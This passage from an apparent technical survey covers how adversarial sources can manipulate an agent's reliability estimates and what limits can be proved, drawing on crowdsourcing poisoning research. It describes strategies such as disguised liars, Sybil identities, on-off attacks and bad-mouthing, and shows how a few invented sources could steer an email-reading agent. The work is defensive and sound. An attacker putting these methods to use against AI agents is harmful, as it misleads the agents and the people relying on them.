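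The joint calculation removes the runaway effect, but it can't replace verification. Merdes and colleagues conclude from their simulations that neither model solves the problem of establishing a source's reliability from its testimony alone. Bovens and Hartmann's model also becomes too strict when it treats reports jointly. In that model a reliable source never errs, so a source that contradicts itself even once must be answering at random. A colleague who corrected a typing mistake would lose all credibility.

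Disagreement can also grow even when agents' prior beliefs don't affect how they judge sources. Henderson and Gebharter show in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* that agents who start with different trust in their sources can diverge in their beliefs as they receive evidence, because they weight it differently. Two assistants with different initial estimates of source reliability could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same emails, until verified outcomes bring their estimates together.

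Judging sources by plausibility is especially harmful when the news is surprising. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that the meeting is on 12 May, and a colleague correctly writes that it has moved to the 13th. An expectation-based learner would lower its estimate of the colleague's reliability, even though the message was correct and useful. An outcome-based learner would record the claim and wait until the meeting took place before updating its estimate.

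Some claims are never verified. *How good is your evidence and how would you know?* (Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow, 2018) reports simulations of agents that used different strategies to estimate the quality of their evidence. In some conditions, agents that misjudged this quality still reached accurate beliefs, and in others no strategy helped. *Knowledge through social networks* describes an alternative, which is to assume a fixed, moderate reliability for unknown sources, such as 0.66. That figure will be wrong for many sources, but a source can't raise it by agreeing with the agent. An agent could use such a value for a stranger's first email and change it only when a claim has been verified.

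## How can an adversary manipulate the reliability estimates?

The methods described so far account for sources that make mistakes, but not for sources that choose their claims to manipulate the reliability estimates. An adversary who wants an agent to believe a particular falsehood can give a source more weight by having it make true claims about other things, or add votes by inventing more sources. Both strategies exploit the fact that truth discovery estimates a source's reliability mainly from whether it agrees with other sources.

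### The source that always lies

Constant lying is the easiest strategy to defeat. A source that lies about everything keeps disagreeing with the others, so its estimated reliability falls and its votes lose weight. On yes/no items, its log-odds weight can turn negative, so that its votes count towards the opposite answer and may make the results more accurate than they would be without it.

Maguluri, Kommuri and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in *Epistemic Typing as a PostgreSQL Table Access Method*, using crowd workers' judgments of whether tweets were positive. They took 1,000 tweets with 20 judgments each and added invented identities that always gave the wrong answer. Accu got 96.4% of the tweets right with one such identity per tweet, and all of them right with five. TruthFinder's weights can't go below zero, so it could not count a liar's answer as evidence against that answer,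 and its accuracy fell from 90.5% to 55.7%.

With ten liars per tweet, Accu got every tweet wrong. On a typical tweet, 14 workers had been right and 6 wrong, so adding ten liars gave the wrong answer a majority of 16 to 14. Accu starts by treating all sources as equally accurate, so it started from this wrong majority and ended in the mirror solution, in which the honest workers look like the liars.

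Tahmasebian, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared eight aggregation methods in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*. As they added workers who were always wrong, the accuracy of majority voting fell almost linearly. Dawid-Skene was among the most robust methods when there were few such workers, but its accuracy fell to zero when they made up 40% to 50% of the total. An attacker whose sources always lie therefore needs nearly as many sources as everyone else combined.

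### Lying only where the vote is close

An attacker with few sources does better by lying rarely. Suppose a source has told the truth on nine items out of ten, so its estimated reliability is 0.9. It lies on a yes/no item that matters to the attacker, while two honest sources with reliability 0.7 tell the truth. A majority vote would reject the lie by two to one. But when votes are weighted by reliability, the odds are 0.9/0.1 = 9 for the lie and (0.7/0.3)² = 5.4 for the truth, so the lie gets a probability of 9/14.4 = 0.62.

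If a third honest source of the same reliability had answered, the honest answers together would have given odds of 12.7 for the truth, and the lie would have had a probability of 0.41. On such an item, the attacker should tell the truth to protect its record. Nine true claims for every lie are enough to keep the record at 0.9. The record may stay above 0.9, because an estimator without ground truth counts any lie it accepts as a correct claim.

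The formula for the weight determines how much influence a source gains from a good record. With log-odds weights, a source rated at 0.99 outvotes five honest sources rated at 0.7. Li and Yu's weight, 2*p* − 1, limits this influence. It gives a liar rated at 0.9 a weight of 0.8 and two honest sources rated at 0.7 a weight of 0.4 each, so the vote is tied. Even a liar with a perfect record would lose to three honest sources rated at 0.7.

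An adversary also has an optimal rate of lying, because a source that lies more often has less weight behind each lie. A source that tells the truth on a fraction *p* of items lies on the other 1 − *p*, and each lie carries the weight log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) if the reliability estimate is accurate. The product of the lying rate and this weight is largest when *p* is about 0.78. Tahmasebian and colleagues observed such an optimum in their experiments, where the accuracy of the more robust methods first fell and then recovered as the attackers answered truthfully more often.

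#### Attacks on Dawid-Skene

In *Attack under Disguise*, Miao and colleagues had a program choose the attackers' answers so as to maximise

(number of estimated answers changed) + λ Σₖ (αₖ + βₖ).

Here αₖ and βₖ are the model's estimates of how often attacker *k* answers correctly when the truth is 1 and when it is 0, and λ sets the importance of looking reliable. The program alternates between running Dawid-Skene on all the answers, honest and malicious, and adjusting the malicious answers in the direction that raises the total. The attackers therefore agree with honest workers on items they can't overturn and lie on the others.

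The researchers added these disguised attackers to three sets of real judgments: whether a smile was genuine, whether two listings described the same product, and whether a tweet was positive. When the attackers made up 27% of the workers, they changed nearly half of the estimated answers about smiles. Attackers who answered at random, or always contradicted the estimated truth, changed very few. Two disguised attackers, each giving 250 answers, changed more than 10% of the 2,134 estimated answers about smiles, even though honest workers had supplied 17,729 answers. Dawid-Skene rated the disguised attackers highly compared with the honest workers.

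The attack was much weaker on the tweets, where it changed at most about 2% of the answers. Each tweet had 20 honest answers, compared with about eight for each smile. Tahmasebian and colleagues also found that attacks did less damage when each item had more answers. An agent's memory has only two or three claims about most items, which makes it more vulnerable.

These figures count any changed answer as a success for the attack, even when a wrong answer becomes right. Tahmasebian and colleagues therefore measured accuracy against known answers instead. In one test, the attackers lied about a fifth of the product comparisons and told the truth about the rest. As the number of attackers grew, accuracy on the targeted items fell, but overall accuracy rose because most of the attackers' answers were true. Someone who watched only overall accuracy would have concluded that the new workers were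 an improvement. Dawid-Skene, which had resisted constant liars well, was one of the two methods that lost the most accuracy on the targeted items. A neural network that assigns workers no explicit reliability lost less.

#### What the attacker needs to know

The program in *Attack under Disguise* was given every honest answer and the method that would combine them. *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) gave the attacker the same information in a companion experiment on CRH. Thirty phone users answered 19 four-option trivia questions. To change 20% of the answers, disguised attackers had to make up just under 12% of all participants, while attackers who always backed the runner-up answer needed about 21%. The difference came from hopeless questions, such as one where the leading answer has 100 votes and the next has two. Backing the runner-up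 there lowers the attackers' weight without changing the result. With only 19 questions, though, 20% is about four answers.

In *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, Chen, Yang and colleagues dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the aggregation method. Their attackers planned against a substitute method such as Dawid-Skene, and could also choose which items to answer. The attackers made up 3% to 6% of the workers, and each answered half the items. Across eight methods, they overturned an average of 11% to 55% of the answers that had been right, depending on the data set. Knowing the honest workers' answers mattered far more than knowing the method. When the attackers could see those answers for only 30% of the items and answered only those items, they overturned less than 2%.

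An agent's private channels therefore give it some protection. Anyone can read what other websites say about a supplier and find the items they disagree on, but an outsider usually can't see what the colleague and the secretary have written to the agent.

Testing sources on a few items with known answers helps less against disguised liars than against careless sources. Chen and colleagues gave all workers a hidden test of ten such items, chosen at random. The attackers scored higher than honest workers on two of the four data sets (0.87 against 0.80, and 0.91 against 0.79) and lower on the other two (0.75 against 0.84, and 0.74 against 0.84). A source that lies on 5% of items has a 36% chance of passing all of 20 random checks. An agent should therefore also verify the claims that would do the most harm if false, whatever the source's record.

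### Shifting a number

When claims are numeric, an attacker can succeed without making any claim that looks false. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attacked CRH and the Gaussian Truth Model. The Gaussian Truth Model assumes that each source's errors follow a normal distribution, and it averages the claims after weighting each source by 1/σ², where σ² is the estimated variance of its errors. The attackers had to keep every value between the lowest and highest honest claims about the item, so a search for outliers would not have caught them.

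One test used ratings of the emotion in 700 short texts, on a scale from −100 to 100, with ten honest ratings per text. When 10% of the workers were malicious, CRH's error on the targeted texts, measured as the average squared difference between the estimates before and after the attack, rose to 93.69. The square root of this is 9.7, so the attack typically moved an estimate by about ten points on the 200-point scale. The shift was modest, but it took only one malicious rating per text. In an unweighted average of eleven ratings, the malicious one would have had to be about 106 points from the honest average to have the same effect, so much of the shift presumably came from the weight the attackers had gained.

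The attackers gave up on targets where they had little chance of moving the estimate. They stayed close to the honest ratings there, which raised their weights on all the other texts. In a test with 20% malicious workers, their weights ended up higher than those of honest workers. Attackers who gave random values, or always the highest honest value, did much less damage.

#### Two defences

Fang and colleagues tested two defences. The first, median of weighted averages, sorts the claims about an item by value, divides them into groups, and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. Suppose six honest sources with weight 1 estimate a price at 98, 99, 100, 100, 101 and 102, and three attackers with weight 5 all say 110. The weighted average of all nine claims is 107.1. With three groups of three, the group averages are 99, 101 and 110, so the median is 101. Giving the attackers more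 weight would not change this median, because their claims are all in the top group.

The other defence removes the most influential sources before estimating anything. It measures a source's influence by how much the estimates change without it:

φ(*u*) = (1/*n*ᵤ) Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ₋ᵤ)²,

where *n*ᵤ is the number of claims that source *u* made, *x*ᵢ is the estimate for item *i* from all the sources, and *x*ᵢ₋ᵤ is the estimate without *u*.

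Both defences reduced the error. Removing influential sources reduced it more than the median method did, but the comparison is unequal because the removal method was given the number of attackers. Neither defence was reliable when there were many attackers. With 30% malicious workers, the median method still had an error of 14.57 on a set of temperature forecasts, equivalent to a shift of about 3.8 degrees.

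Both methods would be hard for an agent to use. If an item has only three claims, dividing them into three groups gives the plain median, so the reliability estimates no longer affect the answer. With two claims, there is no middle group. Removing influential sources is riskier still, because influence is not evidence of dishonesty. The secretary, for example, would be among the first sources removed, because the secretary's calendar entries often outweigh two less reliable sources.

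### One party with many identities

An attacker who can create sources can set up Sybil identities, which are apparently separate sources that one party runs, such as a set of websites or email accounts. If they all assert the same falsehood, truth discovery may treat their agreement as evidence that they are reliable, so the attacker doesn't need to build a good record for each one.

Maguluri and colleagues tested this on listings from 50 of the booksellers in the TruthFinder experiments. For each of 100 books with known authors, they added invented booksellers that all named the same wrong author. The table gives the percentage of books for which each method chose the right authors.

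| Method | 1 invented shop | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRH | 58 | 59 | 59 | 23 |
| CATD | 55 | 55 | 42 | 10 |
| Accu | 53 | 53 | 29 | 6 |
| TruthFinder | 53 | 47 | 12 | 1 |
| Ranking by kind of claim | 63 | 63 | 63 | 63 |

The attack depended on the invented shops naming the same wrong author. When the same number of invented shops each named a different wrong author, all four truth discovery methods kept their original scores, even with ten invented shops per book. RA-RAG also coped with a majority of bad sources because their wrong answers were not coordinated.

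#### How many identities are enough

Maguluri and colleagues propose a simple rule for the number of identities that will overturn an item:

*k*\* ≈ ρ · *h*.

Here *h* is the number of honest sources that give the correct answer in its most common form, and ρ is a constant close to 1 that depends on the method. An attacker therefore needs about *h* identities. For the books, the median of *h* was 4, and the steepest losses came between three and ten identities.

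Differences in wording can lower *h* because it counts only the sources that give the true value in its most common form. If four shops name the right author but two write "O'Leary, Timothy J." and two write "Timothy J O'Leary", *h* is only 2. An agent has to match different wordings of the same value anyway, and doing so also raises the number of identities an attacker needs.

The rule fitted the tweets less well. The median of *h* was 14, but CATD and Accu got every tweet wrong with only ten identities, probably because honest mistakes help the attacker when there are only two possible answers. With 14 honest workers right and 6 wrong, a plain vote changes after nine lies rather than fourteen. CRH stayed at 95% accuracy with ten identities but got every tweet wrong with twenty.

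Reliability weighting improves accuracy below the threshold but reduces it above. With up to five identities per tweet, CRH, CATD and Accu scored 4 to 26 percentage points higher than a plain vote. With ten, CATD and Accu scored 29 points lower than the vote. For an agent, the threshold will often be very low. If only the colleague and the secretary know when a meeting takes place, an adversary could determine which date the agent accepts by inventing two or three sources.

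The experiment did not include copy detection, which might have raised the threshold. Grouping sources by how often they agree, as Berti-Equille did, might also have helped, although an attacker can make Sybil identities harder to group by having them disagree about items that don't matter to the attack.

#### Ranking claims by kind

The last row of the table shows KNDB, a database extension that Maguluri and colleagues built. KNDB labels every stored claim as measured, derived or inferred, and a measured claim always overrides an inferred one, however many sources repeat the inferred claim. The database assigns the label from information it already has about the source, so a source can't get a better label by forging a high confidence.

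For the books, a claim counted as measured if it came from one of the shops with the most listings and that shop usually wrote author names in a standard format. For the tweets, a claim counted if the worker had scored in the top third on a separate qualification test. Invented identities had no listings history or test results, so the system never ranked them above a qualified source.

In the comparison with truth discovery, KNDB therefore had the advantage of outside evidence about the sources, which for the tweets was a set of 20 verified items. Its constant score shows that an attacker can't use votes to change a ranking that ignores them, but the ranking still depends on the quality of the outside evidence.

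On the tweets, KNDB scored 92.7%, lower than CRH, which scored about 95% with up to ten identities, and Accu, which reached 100% with five. On three benchmarks of changing facts, KNDB scored zero because it settles ties in favour of the earlier claim and the expected answer is the later one. Maguluri and colleagues also describe an attack that defeats the ranking altogether. An identity that first does well on the qualification test, or first publishes many correct listings, counts as a qualified source when it begins to lie.

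### A good record before one valuable lie

Research on online markets and device networks has long dealt with sources that build trust in order to exploit it. *A Dynamic Framework of Reputation Systems for an Agent Mediated e-market* (2011) describes sellers who deliver many cheap goods honestly and then cheat on a few expensive ones. The reputation score counts every sale equally, so the fraud hardly affects it. A seller who plans to leave the market has even less reason to protect its reputation and can exploit all of it at once.

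Any estimator that counts right and wrong claims has this weakness. Suppose a source makes 100 true claims about trivial matters and then tells one lie. The table compares a plain count of verified claims with two counts that use a forgetting factor. Each count starts with one right and one wrong claim already added. The third column gives the number of honest sources with reliability 0.7 that the lie can outvote on a yes/no item.

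| Estimator | Estimate before the lie | Honest sources outvoted | Estimate once the lie comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 0.99 | 5 | 0.98 |
| Forgetting factor 0.98 | 0.98 | 4 | 0.96 |
| Forgetting factor 0.90 | 0.92 | 2 | 0.83 |

With a plain count, the lie outweighs five honest sources and lowers the liar's reliability estimate by one percentage point. Strong forgetting lowers the highest estimate a source can reach and makes the estimate fall further after a lie, from 0.92 to 0.83. But the estimate also recovers faster, regaining half of that drop after seven more true claims.

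A patient source can exploit this by alternating between true and false claims. *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* (2025) calls the pattern an on-off attack and describes it by the number of good actions between bad ones. A source that kept making nine true claims and then telling one lie would maintain the record of 0.9 in the earlier example. *Trust Management in the Internet of Everything* (2022) describes a variant in which the source behaves well only when its reputation has fallen too low. If an agent believed every source rated above 0.8, such a source could lie about one item in five and still be believed.

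Several truth discovery methods reward a long record of trivial claims. Sums gives a source more trust for making more claims that others believe. CATD gives less weight to sources with short records, which is sensible when sources are honest, but it also means that a source with 200 correct claims about public holidays gets more weight on a payment than a source with two correct claims about payments. The guarantee for multiplicative weights still holds, but it limits only the number of mistakes and not the harm they do.

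*Blockchain for Trust and Reputation Management in Cyber-physical Systems* (2021) recommends giving more weight to recent or important evidence. Weighting by importance is more useful here. If the agent estimates reliability separately for payments, a source can't become credible about a bank account by getting a thousand dates right. But a source will usually have made few claims about payments, and the usual remedy for sparse data is to use its whole record, which the attacker has prepared. For high-stakes items, the agent should instead use a low fixed reliability estimate or check the claim independently.

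Late verification gives the attacker more time. The e-market framework uses the term "reputation lag" for the delay between cheating and losing reputation. If an agent learns only at the end of the month which invoices were genuine, a source can submit false ones all month while keeping its old score.

A source with a ruined record can return under a new name, which researchers call whitewashing. This benefits the source whenever the agent's starting estimate for strangers is higher than its estimate for that source. If an agent starts strangers at 0.66, every source rated below that would gain from a new email address. A lower starting estimate removes the incentive but also penalises honest newcomers, and *Trust and Reputation in Data Sharing* describes errors in both directions as harmful.

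The crowdsourcing experiments described above do not measure this attack, because their attackers did not change strategy over time. Tahmasebian and colleagues leave that case to future work. The closest evidence from language models is a test by Zhou and colleagues, in which models kept relying on a peer's perfect record after the peer began giving wrong answers. The test was an extreme case, because the only other peer had a bad record but was now right.

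### Making honest sources look unreliable

An attacker can also lower the weight of sources that contradict it. Where users rate each other, the direct method is to submit false complaints, an attack called bad-mouthing. *Flow-based reputation* (2012) analyses a system that weights each rating by the rater's reputation, and shows that the damage from a false rating is proportional to the attacker's reputation. A source that has built a good record can therefore also discredit others more effectively. The attacker may not have to rate the victim at all, because it can change the ratings of other users whose opinions affect the victim's score.

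An adversary can lower other sources' reliability estimates by winning the vote on a false claim, because the estimator then counts an error against every source that contradicted the claim. This has the same effect as filing false complaints, which truth discovery does not collect.

Return to the disguised source with a record of 0.9 and the two honest sources with records of 0.7. Suppose these records come from 20 verified yes/no items, of which the attacker got 18 right and the honest sources 14 each. On ten further items, which nobody has verified, the attacker lies and both honest sources tell the truth. Expectation-maximisation, with the verified answers held fixed, then gives these estimates:

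| | Attacker | Each honest source | Belief in the ten lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records from verified items | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| After one recount | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| After two recounts | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Limit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| True share of correct claims | 0.60 | 0.80 | |

When the agent first re-estimates reliability, it credits the attacker with 0.62 of a correct answer for each lie and each honest source with only 0.38. This lowers the honest sources' weight, which makes the lies seem more probable, and the next estimate lowers that weight further. By the end, the honest sources have no weight and the agent is 90% sure of each of ten false claims. The final estimates rank the sources in the reverse order of their true reliability.

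Scoring sources only on verified items stops this feedback. The agent would still give the lies a 0.62 probability of being true, because the attacker's good record is real, but the honest sources would keep their reliability estimates of 0.7. Once the agent learned the truth about the ten items, the attacker's estimate would fall to 0.60 and the honest sources' estimates would rise to 0.80. The next lie that contradicted both honest sources would then have a 0.09 probability of being true.

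Discounts for correlated groups create another way to discredit a source. Under Berti-Equille's rule, a source that agrees closely with ten others gets one eleventh of a vote. An attacker could therefore have ten identities repeat everything an honest source says, so that the rule treats all eleven as one group. The ten identities then lie together on the target item, where they have ten elevenths of a vote between them and the honest source has one eleventh. A discount based on provenance is harder to exploit, because the agent can see who published a claim first and doesn't have to penalise the original for being copied.

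Some reputation systems ignore any report that differs too much from what the listener already believes. *Analysis of a Reputation System for Mobile Ad-Hoc Networks with Liars* calculates that, despite false reports, the estimated reputation settles at its true value if the permitted difference is below a critical value, but at a false one if it is above. The change is abrupt, so loosening the test slightly can let liars control a system that was safe. The test also can't prevent liars from making a bad reputation look even worse, because such reports differ little from the truth.

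Like any judgment by plausibility, a strict test would also reject news that is surprising but correct.

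## What limits can be proved on the damage hostile sources do?

Experiments on manipulation test particular attacks, and a cleverer attacker might do more damage. A few theorems limit the damage any attacker can do. Each relies on something that a table of claims doesn't contain, such as a few verified items or an assumption that most sources are honest. A symmetry argument shows why the claims alone are not enough.

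### When the two sides mirror each other

Suppose four sources answer five yes/no questions. A and B are honest, and C and D are hostile. C always contradicts A, and D always contradicts B.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| *Truth if A and B are honest* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
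| *Truth if C and D are honest* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Either A and B are honest and C and D are liars, or the reverse. In both cases, the two honest sources have five and four right answers. Swapping the two pairs and flipping every answer turns one case into the other. A method that uses only the claims must treat both cases alike, so if it gets every item right in one, it gets every item wrong in the other. A method that chose at random would be right half the time.

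In Dawid-Skene, assuming that sources are better than chance on average rules out the mirror solution. That assumption doesn't help here because the four sources average exactly 50% accuracy in both cases.

The hostile pair can lie about just one fact. Suppose the colleague and the secretary say the meeting is on 12 May, and two invented sources that have told the truth about everything else say 14 May. Both pairs have excellent records, and nothing in the table favors either date.

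*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) makes the same point about numerical data. If half the data is fake and looks like the real half shifted by a large amount, nobody can tell which half is real. The paper shows that an algorithm can still often produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. In the meeting example, the list would be 12 May and 14 May, and the agent could give the manager both dates.

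### When most sources are honest

*Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) proves that reliability can be estimated for yes/no items when slightly more than half the sources are honest. Of *n* sources, at least *n*/2 + 2 must follow the one-parameter model, each with an error probability that is below one half and the same on every item. The others may behave in any way, including colluding perfectly, and they don't have to be identified in advance.

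The proof starts from how often two sources agree. If εⱼ and εₖ are their overall error probabilities, the agreement rate is

1 − εⱼ − εₖ + 2εⱼεₖ + 2 Cov(εⱼ, εₖ).

The covariance is positive if the two sources tend to err on the same items. It is zero if either source follows the one-parameter model, because that source's error probability never changes. With ten sources, there are 45 agreement rates but 55 unknowns, and therefore many solutions fit. The method accepts only a solution in which at least *n*/2 + 2 sources have error probabilities below one half and zero covariance with every other source.

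Only one such solution can exist. If there were two, at least *n*/2 + 2 sources would be honest in each, so at least four would be honest in both. The pairwise agreement among three of these determines their error probabilities, as in the earlier calculation with three independent sources. Agreement with one of them then determines every other source's error probability, so the two solutions must be the same.

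Kleindessner and Awasthi construct a case with two solutions in which exactly half the sources follow the model. Each solution makes a different half of the sources look independent and accurate. Every error probability is below one half in both solutions, so even knowing that every source is usually right would not show which solution is correct.

The theorem tolerates 48 hostile sources out of 100, but only 3 out of 10 and none out of 5. It also requires far more data than an agent has. If the measured agreement rates are within β of the true ones, the estimated error probabilities are within a constant times β^(1/4) of the true ones. For ten sources that share 1,000 items, allowing a 5% chance of failure, β is 0.064 and its fourth root is 0.50. Halving the fourth root would take 256 times as many items.

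Collusion can be visible well before the theorem's guarantee applies. If two sources lie together on 5% of items and tell the truth on the rest, they agree every time, while two independent sources with the same reliability would agree 90.5% of the time. However, honest sources that share a base model or struggle with the same hard items also agree too often, so the method could mistake them for adversaries. A single liar among honest sources creates no covariance. If it lies on 5% of items, the method would correctly estimate that it is right 95% of the time and would still give its lies the weight of a 95% reliable source.

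#### Discarding extreme estimates

Ma and Olshevsky prove a similar result for sources that don't all answer the same items. Their method uses the agreement between each pair of sources to get the product of their skills, then puts these products in a matrix with a row and a column for each source. A hostile source can distort its own row and column, but not the entries for pairs of honest sources.

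To estimate one source's skill, the method divides each entry in its row by the current estimate of the other source's skill. With exact data and no adversaries, every division would eventually give the same number. The method removes the *F* highest and *F* lowest results, averages the rest, and repeats this for all the sources. For example, if the results are 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.82 and 0.10, with the last from a hostile source, setting *F* to 1 removes 0.10 and 0.82 and leaves an average of 0.79.

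The proof relies on any hostile value that survives the cut lying between honest ones, which must happen if at most *F* of a source's partners are hostile. The hostile value then can't pull the estimate outside the honest range, and with enough overlap between sources, the honest estimates converge. Ma and Olshevsky give an exact condition for enough overlap. Roughly, in any two separate groups of sources, at least one source must share items with 2*F* + 1 sources outside its own group.

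When the overlaps are random and sparse, the method tolerates a hostile share of about 1/(2 ln ln *n*) among *n* sources. This share shrinks so slowly that it is still 16% for ten billion sources. In tests on 17 crowdsourcing data sets with added adversaries, the method was the most accurate on all but one, where the honest workers were apparently unreliable too.

For an agent, the main obstacle is too little overlap between sources. Guarding against even one hostile partner requires every source to share items with at least three others, and enough items with each to measure their agreement. If the colleague's claims overlap only with those of the secretary and the supplier, the method can't discard anything.

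### When hostile sources can't see the honest answers

In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) describe a method that could in principle work even when most sources are hostile. They assume that the adversaries may know the truth and collude, but can't see the honest sources' answers. The honest sources must follow the Dawid-Skene model and be better than chance, and there must be more than *K*² of them, where *K* is the number of possible answers. Five honest sources out of 100 could therefore be enough for yes/no items, while items with five possible answers require at least 26.

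The method lists how often each source agrees with every other. In the Dawid-Skene model, *K*² numbers describe each honest source, and its agreement rates are weighted sums of these numbers. The honest sources' lists are therefore combinations of at most *K*² basic patterns. This includes the entries for agreement with hostile sources, because the hostile sources' answers don't depend on the honest sources' mistakes. Colluding sources agree with each other in ways these patterns usually can't reproduce, so the method can separate the two groups.

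The agent can't tell which group of sources is honest unless it knows that most sources are honest, or knows one honest source and trusts the group that contains it.

Traganitis and Giannakis tested this with 60 simulated sources and on six real data sets with added adversaries. With one trusted source, the method was more accurate than the alternatives for most shares of adversaries. But it failed to detect adversaries that imitated honest sources and lied on only a few items, because it put all the sources in a single group. The method has no proven error bound, since the researchers left the theoretical analysis to future work.

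The assumption is usually unrealistic for public web pages, because anyone who sets up a false supplier page can first read the real one, copy its mistakes and change only the bank details. It is more plausible when a dated archive shows that the hostile page came first, provided the honest sources didn't copy from it. It may also hold when honest claims come through private channels, such as the colleague's email, or when an attacker publishes one false page for many agents without studying their other sources. An agent can also create the right conditions by asking several people privately before any of them sees the others' answers.

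### How a few verified items break the symmetry

In the table of mirrored sources, verifying item 1 would show that A and B were right and C and D were wrong. If honest sources are right 90% of the time and err independently, this result favors A and B by 81 to 1. Charikar and colleagues call a setting with a little trusted data and a lot of untrusted data the *semi-verified model*. If an algorithm has narrowed the possibilities to *m* candidates, a number of verified points proportional to log *m* should usually be enough to choose among them.

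The verified items must be ones on which the candidates disagree, since random checks can easily miss sources that seldom lie.

Zeng and Shen (2023), in *Semi-Verified PAC Learning from the Crowd*, give an algorithm for labelling data when a fraction α of the sources is honest, with an error probability of at most η on any item, and the rest may do anything. The hostile sources and the mistaken honest ones together make up at most about 1 − (1 − η)α of the pool. If a larger share than this supports an answer, at least one supporter must be honest and not mistaken, so the answer is right.

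The algorithm accepts an answer only if its majority is well above this threshold, to allow for sampling error. Otherwise it verifies the item, removes every source that got it wrong, and starts again. Hostile sources therefore risk removal if they answer falsely.

Each verification removes at least (1 − η)α/8 of the pool, and the algorithm can rely on a plain majority once 70% of the remaining sources are honest. If honest sources never err, each verified item lowers 1/α by at least 1/8, which gives these upper limits:

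| Honest share at the start | Verified items needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 29 |
| 10% | 69 |

These numbers don't grow with the number of items to be labelled. The other requirements are harder to meet. The honest sources' error rate must be below α/16, which is 1.25% if a fifth of the sources are honest. With that share of honest sources, 100 items and a 5% chance of failure, the algorithm also needs about 180 answers per item. An agent with three claims about a meeting can't apply the threshold, because all three may come from the attacker. It can still use the idea of verifying disputed items first.

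Ranking sources precisely takes more verified items than identifying the honest group. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (Heinecke and Reyzin, 2019) shows that the number of verified items an agent needs to find a source within Δ of the best of *n* sources, with failure probability δ, is proportional to log(*n*/δ)/Δ². For ten sources, Δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a standard calculation gives about 1,200 items if every source answers each one. If one source is perfect, about 53 are enough. Heinecke and Reyzin replace the verified answers with majority votes, but this works only when the sources are better than chance on average, so a hostile majority would defeat it.

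### Limiting a source's influence to what it has earned

The guarantees so far require the agent to identify the honest sources. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) instead limits the harm each source can do, without assuming anything about how many are honest. Its *influence limiter* was designed for systems that predict whether a user will like a film or product. When a rater scores an item, the system records how far the score moved its prediction. When the user later rates the item, the system calculates whether that move made the prediction better or worse.

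The algorithm then limits the rater's influence on the next item, so that the most harm it can do is

(its net contribution so far) + *c*/*n*.

Here *n* is the number of fake identities the designer wants to withstand, and *c* is the total damage the designer will accept from them. A new identity has contributed nothing, so it can do at most *c*/*n* of damage. A source that has helped can do more damage later, but its net effect is never worse than −*c*/*n*. An attacker with *n* identities can therefore do at most *c* of net damage.

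An agent could apply the same rule to claims. Suppose it measures error as the squared difference between its belief and the truth, and gives each new source an allowance of 0.01. The agent starts each yes/no item at a belief of 0.5, and the source's "yes" would raise this to 0.9 without a limit. If the answer were no, the error would rise from 0.25 to 0.81, an increase of 0.56. The limiter allows an increase of only 0.01, so the belief moves to about 0.51. If the claim turns out to be true, the improvement adds to the source's allowance.

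| True claims so far | Allowance | Belief after the next "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| 6 | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Ten new identities could together cause at most 0.1 net damage, less than a fifth of the harm from one lie believed at 0.9.

The rule rewards useful claims more than a long record of easy ones. If the agent already gives a fact a probability of 0.99, a source can earn at most 0.0001 by confirming it. If the agent also multiplies each error by the harm it would do, a hundred true claims about meeting dates will earn little influence over a large payment. A source can still tell the truth for a while and then lie, but the damage can't exceed what the source has contributed plus its starting allowance, a limit that multiplicative weights don't provide.

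#### The cost to honest newcomers

The drawback of this protection is that the agent largely ignores honest newcomers at first. In the example, a source needs seven true claims before its claims have full effect, or eleven if the starting allowance is 0.001. Resnick and Sami prove that the information lost from each honest rater is at most proportional to log(*n*/*c*), so increasing the protection tenfold adds a fixed amount to this limit.

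Any system with the same protection provably loses about this much in the worst case. An attacker can have identities guess at random, and it takes many ratings to distinguish an informed source from a lucky guesser. A system that must withstand an unlimited number of fake identities therefore has to ignore every source.

An attacker can create many addresses, which is a serious problem for an inbox that accepts mail from anyone. An agent could limit the total damage from unknown senders by giving them all one shared allowance, but the attacker could use it up and leave nothing for an honest stranger. Giving each organisation its own allowance would be better if creating a convincing organisation is harder than creating an address.

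#### What the guarantee requires

The limiter depends on outcomes, because without them the agent can't tell whether a claim helped. If a source makes 50 claims before the agent learns the truth about any of them, and each could do 0.01 of harm, the total could reach 0.5. The agent would have to divide the allowance among the unverified claims, so a source whose claims are rarely verified would have almost no influence.

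Resnick and Sami's guarantee also covers only the immediate change in a prediction, not indirect damage, such as a false rating that misleads the system about later items. An agent that records provenance could count such damage against the original source, but the theorem doesn't cover this.

Several agents could share the losses involved in finding hostile sources. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considers a community whose members repeatedly decide whether to interact with each other, or with resources such as restaurants. After each interaction, they learn what they gained or lost. If ρ is the largest possible gain or loss and each user has *k* interactions on average, each dishonest user causes the honest users a total loss of at most about ρ*k*^(2/3). This bound doesn't depend on the size of the community and holds even if most users are hostile.

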